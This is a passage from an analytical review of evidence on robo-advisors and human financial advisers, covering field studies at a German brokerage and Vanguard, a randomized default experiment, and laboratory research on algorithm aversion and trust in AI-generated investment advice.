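The Indian clients had at least chosen to open the tool, whereas in 2009 one of Germany's largest brokerages offered free investment advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers. It emailed them and phoned those who didn't reply. A commercial portfolio optimizer produced the recommendations, and the brokerage charged no commissions during the study, so nobody had a reason to push expensive products.

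Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) report in *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* that about 5% of investors accepted the offer of advice, and that those who did hardly followed it. According to *Good Financial Advice* (2011), their short account of the same study, most of those who accepted ignored the recommendations entirely. More than a third went against them, buying securities the optimizer hadn't recommended or selling ones it had recommended keeping.

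Those who accepted were more often male, older, wealthier and more knowledgeable about finance. Customers with the worst past results were the least likely to accept. Among those who accepted, customers who ignored the advice would have gained more from following it than those who did follow it.

To follow the advice, the average customer would have had to replace 75% of her portfolio and cut her share of German stocks from 52% to 31%. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that customers may have found this too complicated or cumbersome. But these were active investors who normally turned over 70% of their holdings every year, so the effort can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also wonder whether customers saw any reason to trust this advice more than what they heard elsewhere.

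### Advice or a default: the online experiment

In all three field studies, people chose whether to use the service. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, instead assigned people at random. They invited 1,000 people in Britain to manage £50 of experimental money for ten weeks, and about 740 took part. At the end, they drew 100 participants and paid out their final balances.

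One group invested alone. Another got weekly recommendations and had to enter a portfolio themselves. The last group came close to full delegation, since the software carried out the recommendations unless participants overrode them, which they could do at any time.

Every week one of three states came up, each equally likely, and it determined what each asset was worth:

| Value of £1 after a week | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Available |
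|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (similar to cash) | £0.90 | £0.90 | £0.90 | Weeks 1–10 |
| B | £2.80 | £0.10 | £0.10 | Weeks 1–10 |
| C | £0.10 | £2.80 | £0.10 | Weeks 4–10 |
| D | £1.20 | £1.20 | £0.36 | Weeks 7–10 |

Asset D is a poor choice because a mix of A, B and C pays more in every state. Someone who puts 40p in A and 30p each in B and C has £1.23 in state 1 or 2 and 42p in state 3. It also makes sense to hold B and C together, since each does well when the other fails.

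Lambrecht and colleagues measured each person's attitude to risk with a choice between five lotteries, and the software based its advice on the answer. They judged portfolios by certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that a person would accept in exchange for a gamble. This captures risk, which the French comparison of returns leaves out. The loss from investing badly is

L = (CE*₁ × … × CE*₁₀ − CE₁ × … × CE₁₀) × £50

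where CE*ₜ is the certainty equivalent of £1 in the best portfolio for that person in week t, and CEₜ is that of the portfolio she actually held. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2023) published the detailed results in an earlier paper under the same title:

| | Alone | Advice only | Default with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolios rebalanced in the right direction | 27% | 46% | Nearly all |
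| Money in asset D | 14% | Just over 5% | Just over 5% |
| People entirely in A in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Average loss | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

Advice saved people £4.63, and putting it into effect by default saved another £2.82. People who only got advice followed it about 25% of the time, and 44% of the time in weeks when they visited the site. The default group followed it 82% of the time. Some people overrode the software to buy the trap, D, and one participant emailed the researchers to explain that it was "clearly the most attractive of the choices".

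The default did not make people lose interest. In the last week, 56% of the default group visited the site, compared with 42% of those who got advice. Most of the default group's visitors were checking or confirming the portfolio.

### Comparing advice-only services with full delegation

The French savers lost almost nothing by keeping control, but in the experiment, people who only got advice lost more than twice as much as those with a default. One reason is that the advice in the experiment left people with more to do. Once a French saver accepted, the software made the whole initial switch, and only the upkeep depended on the saver. The volunteers who got advice started entirely in asset A and had to enter every change themselves.

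Their portfolios also drifted much faster than the French ones, which held about a fifth of their money in stocks and needed attention once a year. £5 in B and £5 in C become £14 and 50p after one week in state 1, so skipping a single adjustment leaves a person with nearly everything in one asset. The £2.82 is good evidence that defaults matter, but a poor guide to how much a real saver would lose. It also rests on the assumption that the advice was right for each person, because Lambrecht and colleagues define the best portfolio as the one the software recommended.

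The default group could reject any portfolio, like everyone else, but they didn't have to approve one. They overrode the software in about 9% of weeks. A service can therefore keep the client in charge by letting her object, which works better than requiring her consent to each trade when the advice is sound and she is busy or nervous. Savers who received the French alerts approved the fewest trades when markets were falling, which shows the weakness of requiring consent.

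The French estimate covers only the 2% of people who subscribed. Bianchi and Brière can't say whether an automatic service would have attracted more people or fewer. Laboratory studies suggest that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output. If so, control has a benefit that comparisons of returns don't measure. In the experiment, close to 80% signed up for the ten weeks whether they expected advice, a default or no help. Bianchi and Brière also hope that savers learn from making their own decisions, but they didn't measure learning.

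If Ruth asks a conversational assistant how to invest her $10,000 and it can't trade for her, she is in much the same position as the German customers, with a list of trades to make herself. She might follow the advice better than they did, since she asked for it, whereas the brokerage approached them. But even good advice could leave her with a poor portfolio if she doesn't follow it.

A default helps clients only if the recommendation behind it is good. The German brokerage earned no commission on its advice, and the software in the experiment had no conflict of interest. If either had recommended funds that paid the firm more, the inertia that kept 82% of the default group's portfolios on the recommended path would have kept them in those funds too. The approval step that costs French savers €9 or €19 a year also gives them a chance to refuse such advice.

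## Vanguard's hybrid service: automated portfolios with a human adviser

Clients of Vanguard's hybrid robo-advisor, Personal Advisor Services, had to speak to a person before the software could trade for them. In February 2019 the service managed $115 billion, more than all other robo-advisors combined, according to a count cited in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024). The study followed more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments at Vanguard before joining the service between 2015 and 2017.

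A new client described her goals, her attitude to risk and how long she planned to invest. The software put her on one of five glide paths and drew up a plan that forecast her cash flow and estimated her chance of reaching a goal such as a secure retirement. According to an earlier draft, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), a human adviser then explained the plan and could adjust it within standard limits. If she accepted, the software made the trades and checked her portfolio every quarter. She could ask her adviser for changes later, but clients seem to have rarely done so. The service cost 0.30% a year on balances under $5 million, plus the costs of the funds.

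### Portfolios before and after joining

On average, clients' holdings changed as follows:

| | Month before joining | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds, as a share of mutual fund holdings | 46% | 81% |
| International funds, as a share of mutual fund holdings | 11% | 31% |
| Stocks | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Fund costs a year | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The share in stocks barely moved. Most of the cash went into bonds, and index funds largely replaced actively managed ones.

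To judge the result, Rossi and Utkus compared each portfolio six months before joining with the one six months after. They left out the months just before people joined because many clients were moving money into cash at that point, which would have made their old portfolios look worse than they were. Returns are expected returns above the safe rate, estimated from how closely each holding follows the world stock market:

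| | Managing alone | Advised |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return a year | 3.22% | 3.03% |
| Volatility | 9.29% | 7.82% |
| Volatility that diversification could remove | 2.93% | 2.12% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.329 | 0.382 |

Total risk fell by 15.8% and the Sharpe ratio rose by 16.1%, while expected return fell slightly. When Rossi and Utkus averaged each client's change instead, the improvement was 10.9%, and with US stocks as the benchmark it was 7.4%. The results were almost the same when they included only people who seemed to keep nearly all their savings at Vanguard, a check they ran because other clients might have held quite different investments elsewhere.

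Rossi and Utkus list lower fees among the benefits, but they mean fund fees. Counting the advisory fee, the typical client's costs rose from 0.23% a year before joining to 0.40% after, or from about $940 to about $1,630 on the median portfolio of $407,652. The expected returns in the table leave out both fund and advisory fees. A rough calculation from the averages gives advised clients a Sharpe ratio about 12% higher than that of people managing alone before these fees, but only about 4% higher after them (0.34 compared with 0.32). The median client was already a fairly sensible investor with low-fee funds, so the software had less to fix than it did for Wealthfront's middle-class newcomers.

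Clients also saved time. They spent an extra 90 minutes on Vanguard's website in the month they joined, but eventually spent about 30 minutes a month less than before, or six hours a year. Rossi and Utkus value those six hours at roughly $450, using an hourly wage inferred from clients' wealth. This assumes that clients still had jobs, though the median client was 65. The six hours also don't account for time spent with the adviser, which came to about two hours a year in the study of Vanguard's advisers described below.

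### Who gained, who joined and who stayed

The worst portfolios improved most. The Sharpe ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.314 at the 5th percentile, but only from 0.404 to 0.424 at the 95th. To find out which clients gained most, Rossi and Utkus analyzed 14 facts about each client with boosted regression trees, a machine-learning method that combines thousands of simple predictions, each made by repeatedly splitting people into groups. The share a client had held in stocks accounted for 78% of the model's explanatory power, and cash holdings came a distant second. Clients who had owned no stocks gained almost 0.3 in Sharpe ratio. The gain shrank quickly as the starting share rose to 10%, and changed little after that. People with few index funds or few foreign investments also tended to gain more.

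Some of this follows from using the Sharpe ratio as the measure. Someone who holds only cash has a ratio close to zero, even if she has good reason to hold cash.

Rossi and Utkus also had records of 319,147 people who had shown interest in the service, 31% of whom joined. People with volatile portfolios, expensive funds, a lot of cash and few foreign investments were more likely to join, the reverse of what happened at the German brokerage. But all the characteristics together explain only about 4% of the variation in who joined.

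There is even less evidence on who stayed. Among otherwise similar clients, those who had paid higher fund fees were about 5% less likely to quit, and those who had held more stocks were 13% more likely to. Both figures are for a typical difference in fees or stock holdings between clients. Little else about a client's old portfolio predicted whether she would leave.

Human contact seemed to matter more. Clients with less than $500,000 had no dedicated adviser, and most spoke to an adviser only when they joined. Those with $500,000 to $1 million had a dedicated adviser, and those with $1 million to $5 million had a more experienced one with fewer clients. After four years, 76% of the lowest tier, 83% of the middle tier and almost 90% of the top tier remained. Rossi and Utkus read this as a sign of how important the human part of the service is. But wealth determined which adviser clients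 got, and richer clients may have stayed for other reasons. Rossi and Utkus control for wealth, but that can't fully separate its effect from the adviser's.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Everyone in the study chose to join, and Rossi and Utkus call their results "descriptive rather than causal". They argue, reasonably, that the software must still have caused the portfolio changes, since clients didn't know its formula and could hardly have matched it by coincidence. The argument is weaker for crediting the service with the benefit to clients, because someone ready to hand over her investments in 2016 might otherwise have bought a target-date fund, which would have made many of the same changes without the advisory fee.

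The figures also cover only clients who stayed at least six months. They averaged 64 years old and had been investing with Vanguard for 15 years. Ruth is much younger and has about a fortieth of the median client's money. Utkus worked in research at Vanguard until August 2020, and Rossi is an unpaid consultant there, which gives him access to the data.

Portfolios also became more alike. A year before clients joined, the share of their portfolios in stocks ranged from 25% at the 10th percentile to 100% at the 90th; afterward it ranged from 40% to 85%. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, sorted advised clients by how the share they held in stocks moved over time and found that 82% fell into a single group. Clients' ages and market movements explained 71% of the variation in their monthly returns. So the questions about goals and risk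 probably made little difference to most portfolios, and a target-date fund would have been a close substitute. Uniformity protects people from their own worst choices, but it also means that a mistake in the formula would reach nearly everyone at once, while human advisers' mistakes vary more.

### Comparing one adviser with another

Greig and colleagues studied what a human adviser adds when software already runs the portfolio. Ideally, they would have assigned advisers to some clients and not others, but Vanguard gave everyone at least some human contact, so they compared clients of different advisers. Their 2023 draft, *Algorithm Aversion*, names Vanguard's service as the source of the data, which run from 2014 to 2018. Greig works at Vanguard, and Utkus is again a co-author.

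The comparison is useful because clients did not choose their adviser. Vanguard matched each new client with an adviser who was free for the first call and had room for more clients. The resulting groups were similar in wealth, portfolios and past returns. They differed slightly in age, sex and time at Vanguard, but adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results.

Greig and colleagues rated advisers by how many of their clients stayed. The obvious way to do this has a flaw. If Ruth quits, her departure lowers her adviser's score, and the low score then appears to predict that she would quit. They therefore used a leave-one-out measure, which gives each client a separate score for her adviser:

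score for client i = other clients of her adviser who stayed ÷ all other clients of her adviser

Suppose an adviser has 20 clients and two quit. For a client who stayed, 17 of the other 19 stayed, so the score is 89%. For a client who quit, it is 18 out of 19, or 95%. Her own decision never counts. If advisers made no difference, the choices of an adviser's other clients would say nothing about hers. Greig and colleagues split the scores at the median and compared the two halves:

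| | High-retention adviser | Low-retention adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Still enrolled after one year | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Still enrolled after three years | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| Chance of quitting in the month after a gain | 0.35% | 0.45% |
| Chance of quitting in the month after a loss | 0.35% | 0.58% |
| Minutes a year with the adviser | 133 | 115 |
| Minutes a year on the website | 401 | 467 |

Most clients stayed whoever advised them, so high-retention advisers kept only about four more clients in a hundred after three years, though that is a large difference relative to the number who left. Their clients were about 25% less likely to quit at any given time, and a bad month didn't make them more likely to leave. When a client's average return since joining was negative, quitting rose in both groups, by 30% with high-retention advisers and 41% with the others.

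The advisers had almost no effect on the investments. Greig and colleagues predicted each client's returns from market returns and the client's share in stocks. Adding the adviser's identity hardly improved the predictions, so the better advisers were not picking better portfolios.

These results measure the value of a good adviser over a less good one. The 2023 draft treats clients with low-retention advisers as roughly comparable to people with a purely automated service, but those clients still spent nearly two hours a year with an adviser, so the value of having any human adviser could be much larger than the measured effect.

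### Contact before and after losses

In Vanguard's meeting logs, the extra 18 minutes a year came almost entirely from meetings that advisers scheduled themselves, beyond the regular check-ins the company required. High-retention advisers spent more time with clients than low-retention advisers did when markets were good, and less when markets were bad. Greig and colleagues conclude that the better advisers built their clients' confidence in advance, while the others were trying to calm people who had already lost money.

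The exit surveys fit this account. Clients who left low-retention advisers more often said they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the investment approach, while those who left high-retention advisers more often mentioned cost or performance. The clients who left low-retention advisers were about 50% more likely to keep investing at Vanguard on their own, so they seem to have lost faith in the service rather than the company.

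This part of the evidence is weaker than the comparison of quitting rates. Random assignment supports the claim that some advisers keep more clients, but it can't show that early meetings are the reason. An adviser who calls in good times may also be better at listening or explaining.

### Putting a price on the adviser

To estimate what the better advisers were worth, Greig and colleagues modeled a client who decides every month whether to stay with the service. She doesn't know how much better it will do than she would alone, and she updates her guess as returns come in. Staying also gives her a benefit unrelated to returns, such as help with taxes or the comfort of being looked after. The adviser can affect how confident she is at the start and how large that benefit is.

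Her learning follows a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + (latest result − old estimate) ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of months of performance data equivalent to a client's current confidence. It is estimated at about 140 months (12 years) for a new client of a low-retention adviser and 235 months (20 years) for a new client of a high-retention one. If the first month's return is 5 percentage points lower than she expected, the client of the low-retention adviser lowers her estimate by 5 ÷ 141, or about 0.035 points a month, which is 0.43 points a year. The other client lowers hers by 0.25 points a year. Neither client had seen any results before that month, so the 12 and 20 years measure how firmly each believes what she has heard.

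Clients of high-retention advisers also get a larger benefit unrelated to returns, and the difference is equivalent to an extra 0.3% a year in returns. This is about the size of the fee, so the service could feel free to them. Altogether, a client of a low-retention adviser would need a one-time payment of 9.6% of her initial wealth to be as well off as she would be with a high-retention adviser. Roughly nine-tenths of the gain comes from the benefit unrelated to returns, and very little from the added confidence.

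The 9.6% is much less certain than the quitting rates. In the model, a client's gain from joining is

(θ + u) × expected months in the service

where θ is the extra monthly return from the service and u is the monthly benefit unrelated to returns. The published estimates imply that clients stay about 100 months with a low-retention adviser and 111 with a high-retention one. About 70% of the difference in value therefore comes from staying longer, and staying longer is only valuable if the service is.

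Greig and colleagues set θ at 0.21% a month, about 2.5% a year, which was the gap between the average returns of advised clients and people investing alone during those years. Rossi and Utkus found that the same service slightly lowered expected returns and improved portfolios mainly by reducing risk. A client who would have earned about as much on her own gains far less from ten more months.

The estimate of u is also hard to accept at face value. Even with a low-retention adviser, it is 0.396% a month, or almost 5% of the client's wealth a year. Greig and colleagues suggest that it may reflect tax and estate planning, or clients who expect better returns than the record supports. A simpler explanation is inertia. Few people quit, and the model can only account for this with a large benefit from staying, because it doesn't include clients who mean to leave but never get around to it.

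### Information, reassurance or persuasion

The adviser may be giving clients information, reassurance or a sales pitch. Greig and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from their data, because the records look the same whether a client stays after a helpful explanation or after skillful persuasion.

The meeting logs suggest that advisers help by giving clients information, since clients whose advisers explained the service early worried less about losses and spent less time on the website. If information were the only reason advisers mattered, they should matter less as clients gain experience and see for themselves how the software behaves. The 2023 draft reports that experienced clients do react less to market turbulence. In the 2025 version, newer clients had a 0.58% chance of quitting after a losing month if they had a low-retention adviser and a 0.37% chance if they had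 a high-retention one. For longer-standing clients, the chances were 0.61% and 0.31%. The gap between advisers was no smaller for longer-standing clients, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that it was larger, and the paper's introduction describes the effect as stronger for newer clients.

Reassurance fits that pattern better, since people can want company in a downturn however long they have been investing. It also fits the model's finding that most of the gain is unrelated to beliefs about returns. But the size of that gain depends on the assumption that clients stay because they benefit, and a persuasive adviser would also keep clients. Vanguard earns fees for as long as clients stay. The study reports the company's gain from a high-retention adviser as 0.26% of assets in one place and 0.16% in another.

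One way to tell reassurance from persuasion would be to test whether the same advisers could also keep clients in an expensive or badly designed service that they ought to leave. Vanguard's service is cheap and well diversified, so keeping clients in it during a downturn probably did most of them no harm, but an equally skilled adviser at a worse firm could do a lot of harm.

### What this means for requiring a human

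If clients mainly need information, a rule should specify what they must understand and when, ideally before their first loss, but it need not specify who tells them. A robo-advisor could send Ruth a clear account of how far her portfolio might fall, and a conversational assistant could answer her questions about it.

If clients need reassurance, that is a good reason to offer a human adviser but a weak reason to require one for everybody. A firm can afford two hours of an adviser's time a year when the median client pays over $1,200 in advisory fees, but Ruth would pay only $30 at the same rate. A firm that had to give her those two hours would raise the fee or turn her away, and she would lose the access that Wealthfront's lower minimum gave people like her.

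A rule requiring human involvement would give every firm a salesperson who could persuade clients to stay. The duty of loyalty would therefore have to cover what advisers tell clients who are thinking of leaving, and regulators would need to know whether firms pay advisers for keeping clients.

European law gives the human a different role, as a check on the machine. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law promotes human intervention in automated decisions, and Article 14 of its AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. Vanguard's service provides little evidence on whether such checks work, because its advisers hardly touched the portfolios. It may even illustrate a risk, since a client who knows that a person is involved may assume that the person has checked the advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a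 German savings bank in which customers followed advice more closely when a banker had a hand in it, mostly because it felt more trustworthy and not because they thought it was better.

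## Experiments on whether people trust algorithms with their money

Every Vanguard client had some contact with an adviser, so the company's records can't show how far clients would have trusted the software alone. Experiments can test this more directly, because a researcher can keep the advice the same and change only its source. The results seem to conflict. In some experiments people turn down an algorithm that would have earned them money, and in others they prefer an algorithm to a professional.

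### Aversion and appreciation

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that forecast outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that algorithms beat human judges. In this literature, an algorithm is any fixed rule for turning data into a forecast, even one as simple as a weighted sum. Later researchers pooled 136 studies of health and behavior and found that algorithms were about 10% more accurate on average. Yet many forecasters kept relying on human judgment, and the explanations for this were mostly anecdotal.

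Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested an explanation in *Algorithm Aversion*, that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read the details of real past applicants and predicted each one's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Some participants first did 15 practice rounds, in which they saw how their own forecasts turned out, how the model's did, or both, while others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus over ten more rounds, which paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result.

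Most people who knew nothing about the model's record chose it. Those who had watched it perform were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.0 among people who skipped the practice and 2.5 among those who saw only the model's results. Seeing their own results had little effect on people's confidence in themselves. The pattern held when participants forecast airline traffic, where their error was almost twice the model's, and when they chose between the model and another participant's forecasts.

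Rejecting the model was an understandable mistake. In the admissions study, its forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. But under the bonus rule, the model was right less than a fifth of the time, so anyone who watched 15 of its forecasts probably saw about 12 misses.

The same researchers then looked for a remedy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, told 288 people that a model for predicting students' math scores was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it over their own. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. A follow-up with 816 people varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

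| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People could move each forecast by up to two percentiles, and they moved it by an average of 1.3. Changes that small hardly matter when a forecast is typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles. In a third study, people who could modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

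The opposite finding came from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. They ran six experiments that measured how much weight people give to advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Ruth guesses that a fund will return 4% a year, an adviser tells her 8%, and she revises her guess to 6%. She has moved halfway toward the advice, so she gave it a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues found that people gave advice too little weight in general, but gave it more when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, even though they knew nothing about how the algorithm worked. They also point out that talk of aversion to algorithms seems inconsistent with everyday behavior, since people already rely on algorithms for directions, dates and, in Betterment's case, investments.

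Algorithm aversion usually means preferring a human's judgment even when the algorithm does as well or better, and algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because an algorithm produced it. The same person could show both, and the experiments on them partly test different things. Dietvorst and colleagues made people commit to one of two forecasters for a whole series of forecasts, while Logg and colleagues let people keep their own opinion and measured how far the advice moved it.

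### Choosing who invests the money

In 2020, researchers reported five experiments, with 3,828 participants in total, on whether people want algorithms to manage investments. They focused on morally controversial companies because they expected people to trust machines least in ethical matters. Participants found it less acceptable for an algorithm to exclude controversial stocks on its own than for a human fund manager to do so. Telling them that the exclusions might cost them money did not change this gap. Across the five experiments, the preference for humans averaged 0.39 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 65% of people rated the human manager above the algorithm's average rating.

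The experiments support a moderate preference for human managers, but give only mixed support to the theory that moral questions make it stronger. People were also averse to algorithms that handled ordinary stocks. In an experiment with real payments, participants showed no general aversion, but they were less likely to choose the algorithm for controversial stocks. In the last experiment, participants were again averse to algorithms, and equally so for both kinds of company.

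Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, found no aversion to algorithms among young adults who could tie their payment to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. The participants wanted high returns and didn't much care whether a human or an algorithm earned them. They also lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the human after it did badly. Many were still slow to switch to the algorithm because they couldn't separate skill from luck.

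It is hard to tell from investment returns which manager is better. Suppose an algorithm earns an average of one percentage point more a year than a human manager, and each one's returns typically vary by 12 percentage points a year, independently of the other's. The algorithm will be ahead in only about 52% of years, and its chance of being ahead over a decade is still only about 57%. People who choose a manager by past returns, as these participants did, will often choose the worse one.

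Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors*, gave laboratory participants a series of diversification tasks that they could delegate to a robo-advisor, which always made the choice with the highest expected payment. Participants could see how efficient it was, but they used it only about 40% of the time and earned less as a result. Many split their money evenly among the available investments, a rule of thumb that ignores how those investments behave. When they decided on behalf of someone else, they tried harder and did better, but they still used the robo-advisor only about 40% of the time.

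Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2019), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, added human professionals to the comparison. They recruited 550 members of the Swedish public and 408 people who worked in finance as analysts, traders, fund managers, brokers and investment advisers. Each member of the public made 25 decisions about how to split 100 kronor between two or five assets, whose returns depended on a coin toss. Here is one of the simplest:

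| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset A, return per krona | 0.00 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Asset B, return per krona | 3.60 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| 80 kronor in A, 20 in B | 72 | 96 | 84 |
| 60 kronor in A, 40 in B | 144 | 72 | 108 |

Both portfolios earn at least 72 kronor, so anyone who chooses the 80/20 split gives up 24 kronor on average and gets no extra protection. Holzmeister and colleagues used choices like this to measure how good each person was at the task.

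After participants made the 25 decisions, Holzmeister and colleagues offered to replace their choices with those of an algorithm or a finance professional. One group could choose an algorithm that would maximize expected profit at whatever level of risk the participant named. Another could choose a professional who would earn exactly what the client earned, and a third could choose a professional who got a flat 200 kronor. Of those offered the algorithm, 37.9% delegated, compared with 25.9% of those offered the professional who shared the client's result and 16.9% of those offered the one on flat pay. Among people who did delegate, the three groups were willing to pay about the same amount to do so.

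The professional on flat pay had no reason to cheat the client but also nothing to gain from doing well, and people who knew this reacted to it. People who made worse decisions were also more likely to delegate, especially to the algorithm. This is encouraging because the opposite happened at the German brokerage, where the customers with the worst results were the least likely to accept free advice.

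Holzmeister and colleagues also asked the participants who invest in real life how much they delegate, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 3.4 for finance professionals and 1.7 for algorithms, although participants had preferred algorithms in the experiment. People who delegated in the experiment reported delegating somewhat more in real life, but the correlation was only about 0.15. One reason for the reversal may be that Swedish banks had seldom offered people an algorithm. Participants may also have trusted researchers' software more than a bank's. The instructions also promised that the algorithm would maximize expected profit, which no real firm can guarantee.

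Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, found a similar reversal with ChatGPT. He ran three experiments with 1,176 people, whose payment depended on their decisions. Participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when Merkle let participants choose an adviser before seeing any advice, most picked the professional. He concludes that people are unsure what AI can do until they read what it recommends.

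The recommendations came from different sources, so the higher rate may reflect better advice as well as a better opinion of ChatGPT. Merkle's explanation of a related result suggests that the content of the advice mattered. The preference for AI shrank when participants saw how their investments were doing along the way, and he thinks these results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations.

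### When a banker has the final say

Many firms would have a person check a machine's advice instead of relying on either alone. Yang and colleagues studied this arrangement at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained a neural network on more than a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right 73% of the time on loans it hadn't seen. Then 27 of the bank's advisers assessed a sample of the loans, saw the network's risk rating, and gave a final recommendation to invest or not. They agreed with the network's recommendation in 70% of cases. Their changes had no statistically detectable effect on accuracy.

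In the fall of 2021, research assistants approached customers visiting two branches. The analysis covers 130 of them. For each of ten loans, customers got €100 to invest or keep, and they decided once before and once after receiving advice. The assistants told each customer, chosen at random, that the advice came from an AI, from a banker who had worked with an AI, or from a banker. The last group got the same advice as the second, with no mention of the AI.

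Customers who knew that a banker had the final say were 15.5 percentage points more likely to end up with the recommended decision than those who got advice from the AI alone. On the four loans for which both groups got identical advice, 79% followed it when it came from the banker and AI together, compared with 68% when it came from the AI alone. The effect was 21 points on risky loans and too small to distinguish from zero on safer ones. Leaving out the AI made no significant difference, so customers seem to have cared that a person was involved, not that human and machine were combined.

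Yang and colleagues repeated the test online with 87 usable participants, who all received the same advice and were told that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. The banker's involvement still raised the share of decisions that followed the advice by 7 points, even though participants had estimated before seeing the advice that the AI would be right about 70% of the time and a banker less often.

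Yang and colleagues offer emotional trust as the explanation, meaning that people feel comfortable relying on an adviser, as opposed to believing that the adviser is competent. Participants who felt unsure about their decisions reported more emotional trust when a banker was involved, but their belief in the adviser's competence did not change in the same way. The evidence against a perceived improvement in quality is fairly strong, but the evidence for emotional trust is weaker. Accounting for emotional trust reduces the average effect in the online experiment only from 7.1 points to 5.9. For the least certain participants, emotional trust accounts for about 4 points, with a margin of error that runs from almost zero to nearly 8.

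Customers gained from following the advice in this case. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were about 45% higher when a banker was involved, almost entirely because of the riskier loans. But seven of the ten recommendations were right in both versions, and Yang and colleagues warn that customers could be worse off if they rely on a banker and an AI whose advice is poor.

### Advice that sounds professional

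People also judge advice by how it reads. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 American adults eight invented money problems, on subjects such as credit-card debt, emergency savings and a portfolio concentrated in one stock. They wrote three versions of the advice for each problem, all with the same facts, figures and recommendation. One had the neutral, impersonal tone of an AI system, another the measured tone of a certified financial planner, and the third the chatty tone of an online forum, with references to personal experience. Some participants saw an accurate label for the source, some a wrong one, and some no label.

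Participants found the planner's style clearer and better reasoned than the AI style, by a third of a standard deviation, and worried less that it was misleading or would cause financial harm. When they ranked all three versions of the advice on a new problem, 47% put the planner's style first, 29% the forum's and 24% the AI's. The result was almost the same among people who saw no labels. An "expert" label made the source seem more knowledgeable whatever the style, but labeling advice as AI had no significant effect on any of the participants' initial judgments.

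No planner wrote the winning advice. Kapadia and colleagues took a ChatGPT response to each problem and rewrote it by hand in the other styles. A company could get a similar advantage by instructing its chatbot to write like a planner. Kapadia and colleagues distinguish between looking authoritative and having the expertise, review and responsibility that justify authority, and they recommend telling users who produced or checked a piece of advice. Participants had no money at stake. They rated advice for fictional people and said whether they would feel comfortable following it, so the evidence is about attitudes.

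The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* reports that people consistently rate human advisers as more competent than AI advisers. But fear of being judged can keep clients from admitting embarrassing mistakes to a knowledgeable person. Ruth might tell a chatbot about her $6,000 of credit-card debt but not mention it to a banker she trusts more, and she would then get worse advice from the banker.

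### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the alternative to the algorithm is clear:

| Study | Alternative to the algorithm | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Filiz and colleagues | Deciding for themselves | Used the algorithm about 40% of the time |
| Holzmeister and colleagues | Deciding for themselves | 38% delegated to an algorithm, 17% to 26% to a professional |
| Germann and Merkle | A human fund manager | Followed returns, with no strong preference |
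| Merkle, choosing in advance | A financial professional | Mostly chose the professional |
| Merkle, after receiving advice | A financial professional | Followed ChatGPT more often |
| Yang and colleagues | An AI whose advice a banker finalizes | Followed the banker's version more often |

Filiz and colleagues interpret their 40% as aversion, while Holzmeister and colleagues interpret their 38% as appreciation. Both descriptions are fair, because most people kept making their own decisions when an algorithm would probably have made better ones, but the algorithm was still more popular than a professional they didn't know. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments were also more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves, which hints at the same pattern. People who pick their own stocks may therefore resist a robo-advisor, while those who have already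 decided to get help may be happy with one.

Take-up depends on what people think of a service before they have used it, and at that stage Merkle's participants favored the professional. Low take-up of robo-advisors may therefore be weak evidence of how people would react to the advice itself. A conversational assistant largely avoids this obstacle, because Ruth can read its advice before she commits to anything.

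People's answers to Holzmeister and colleagues' survey questions about real life reflected which services they had come across as well as what they preferred. The experiments on controversial stocks relied partly on what participants found acceptable for an algorithm to do, but people can disapprove of an algorithm in principle and still use one that makes them money.

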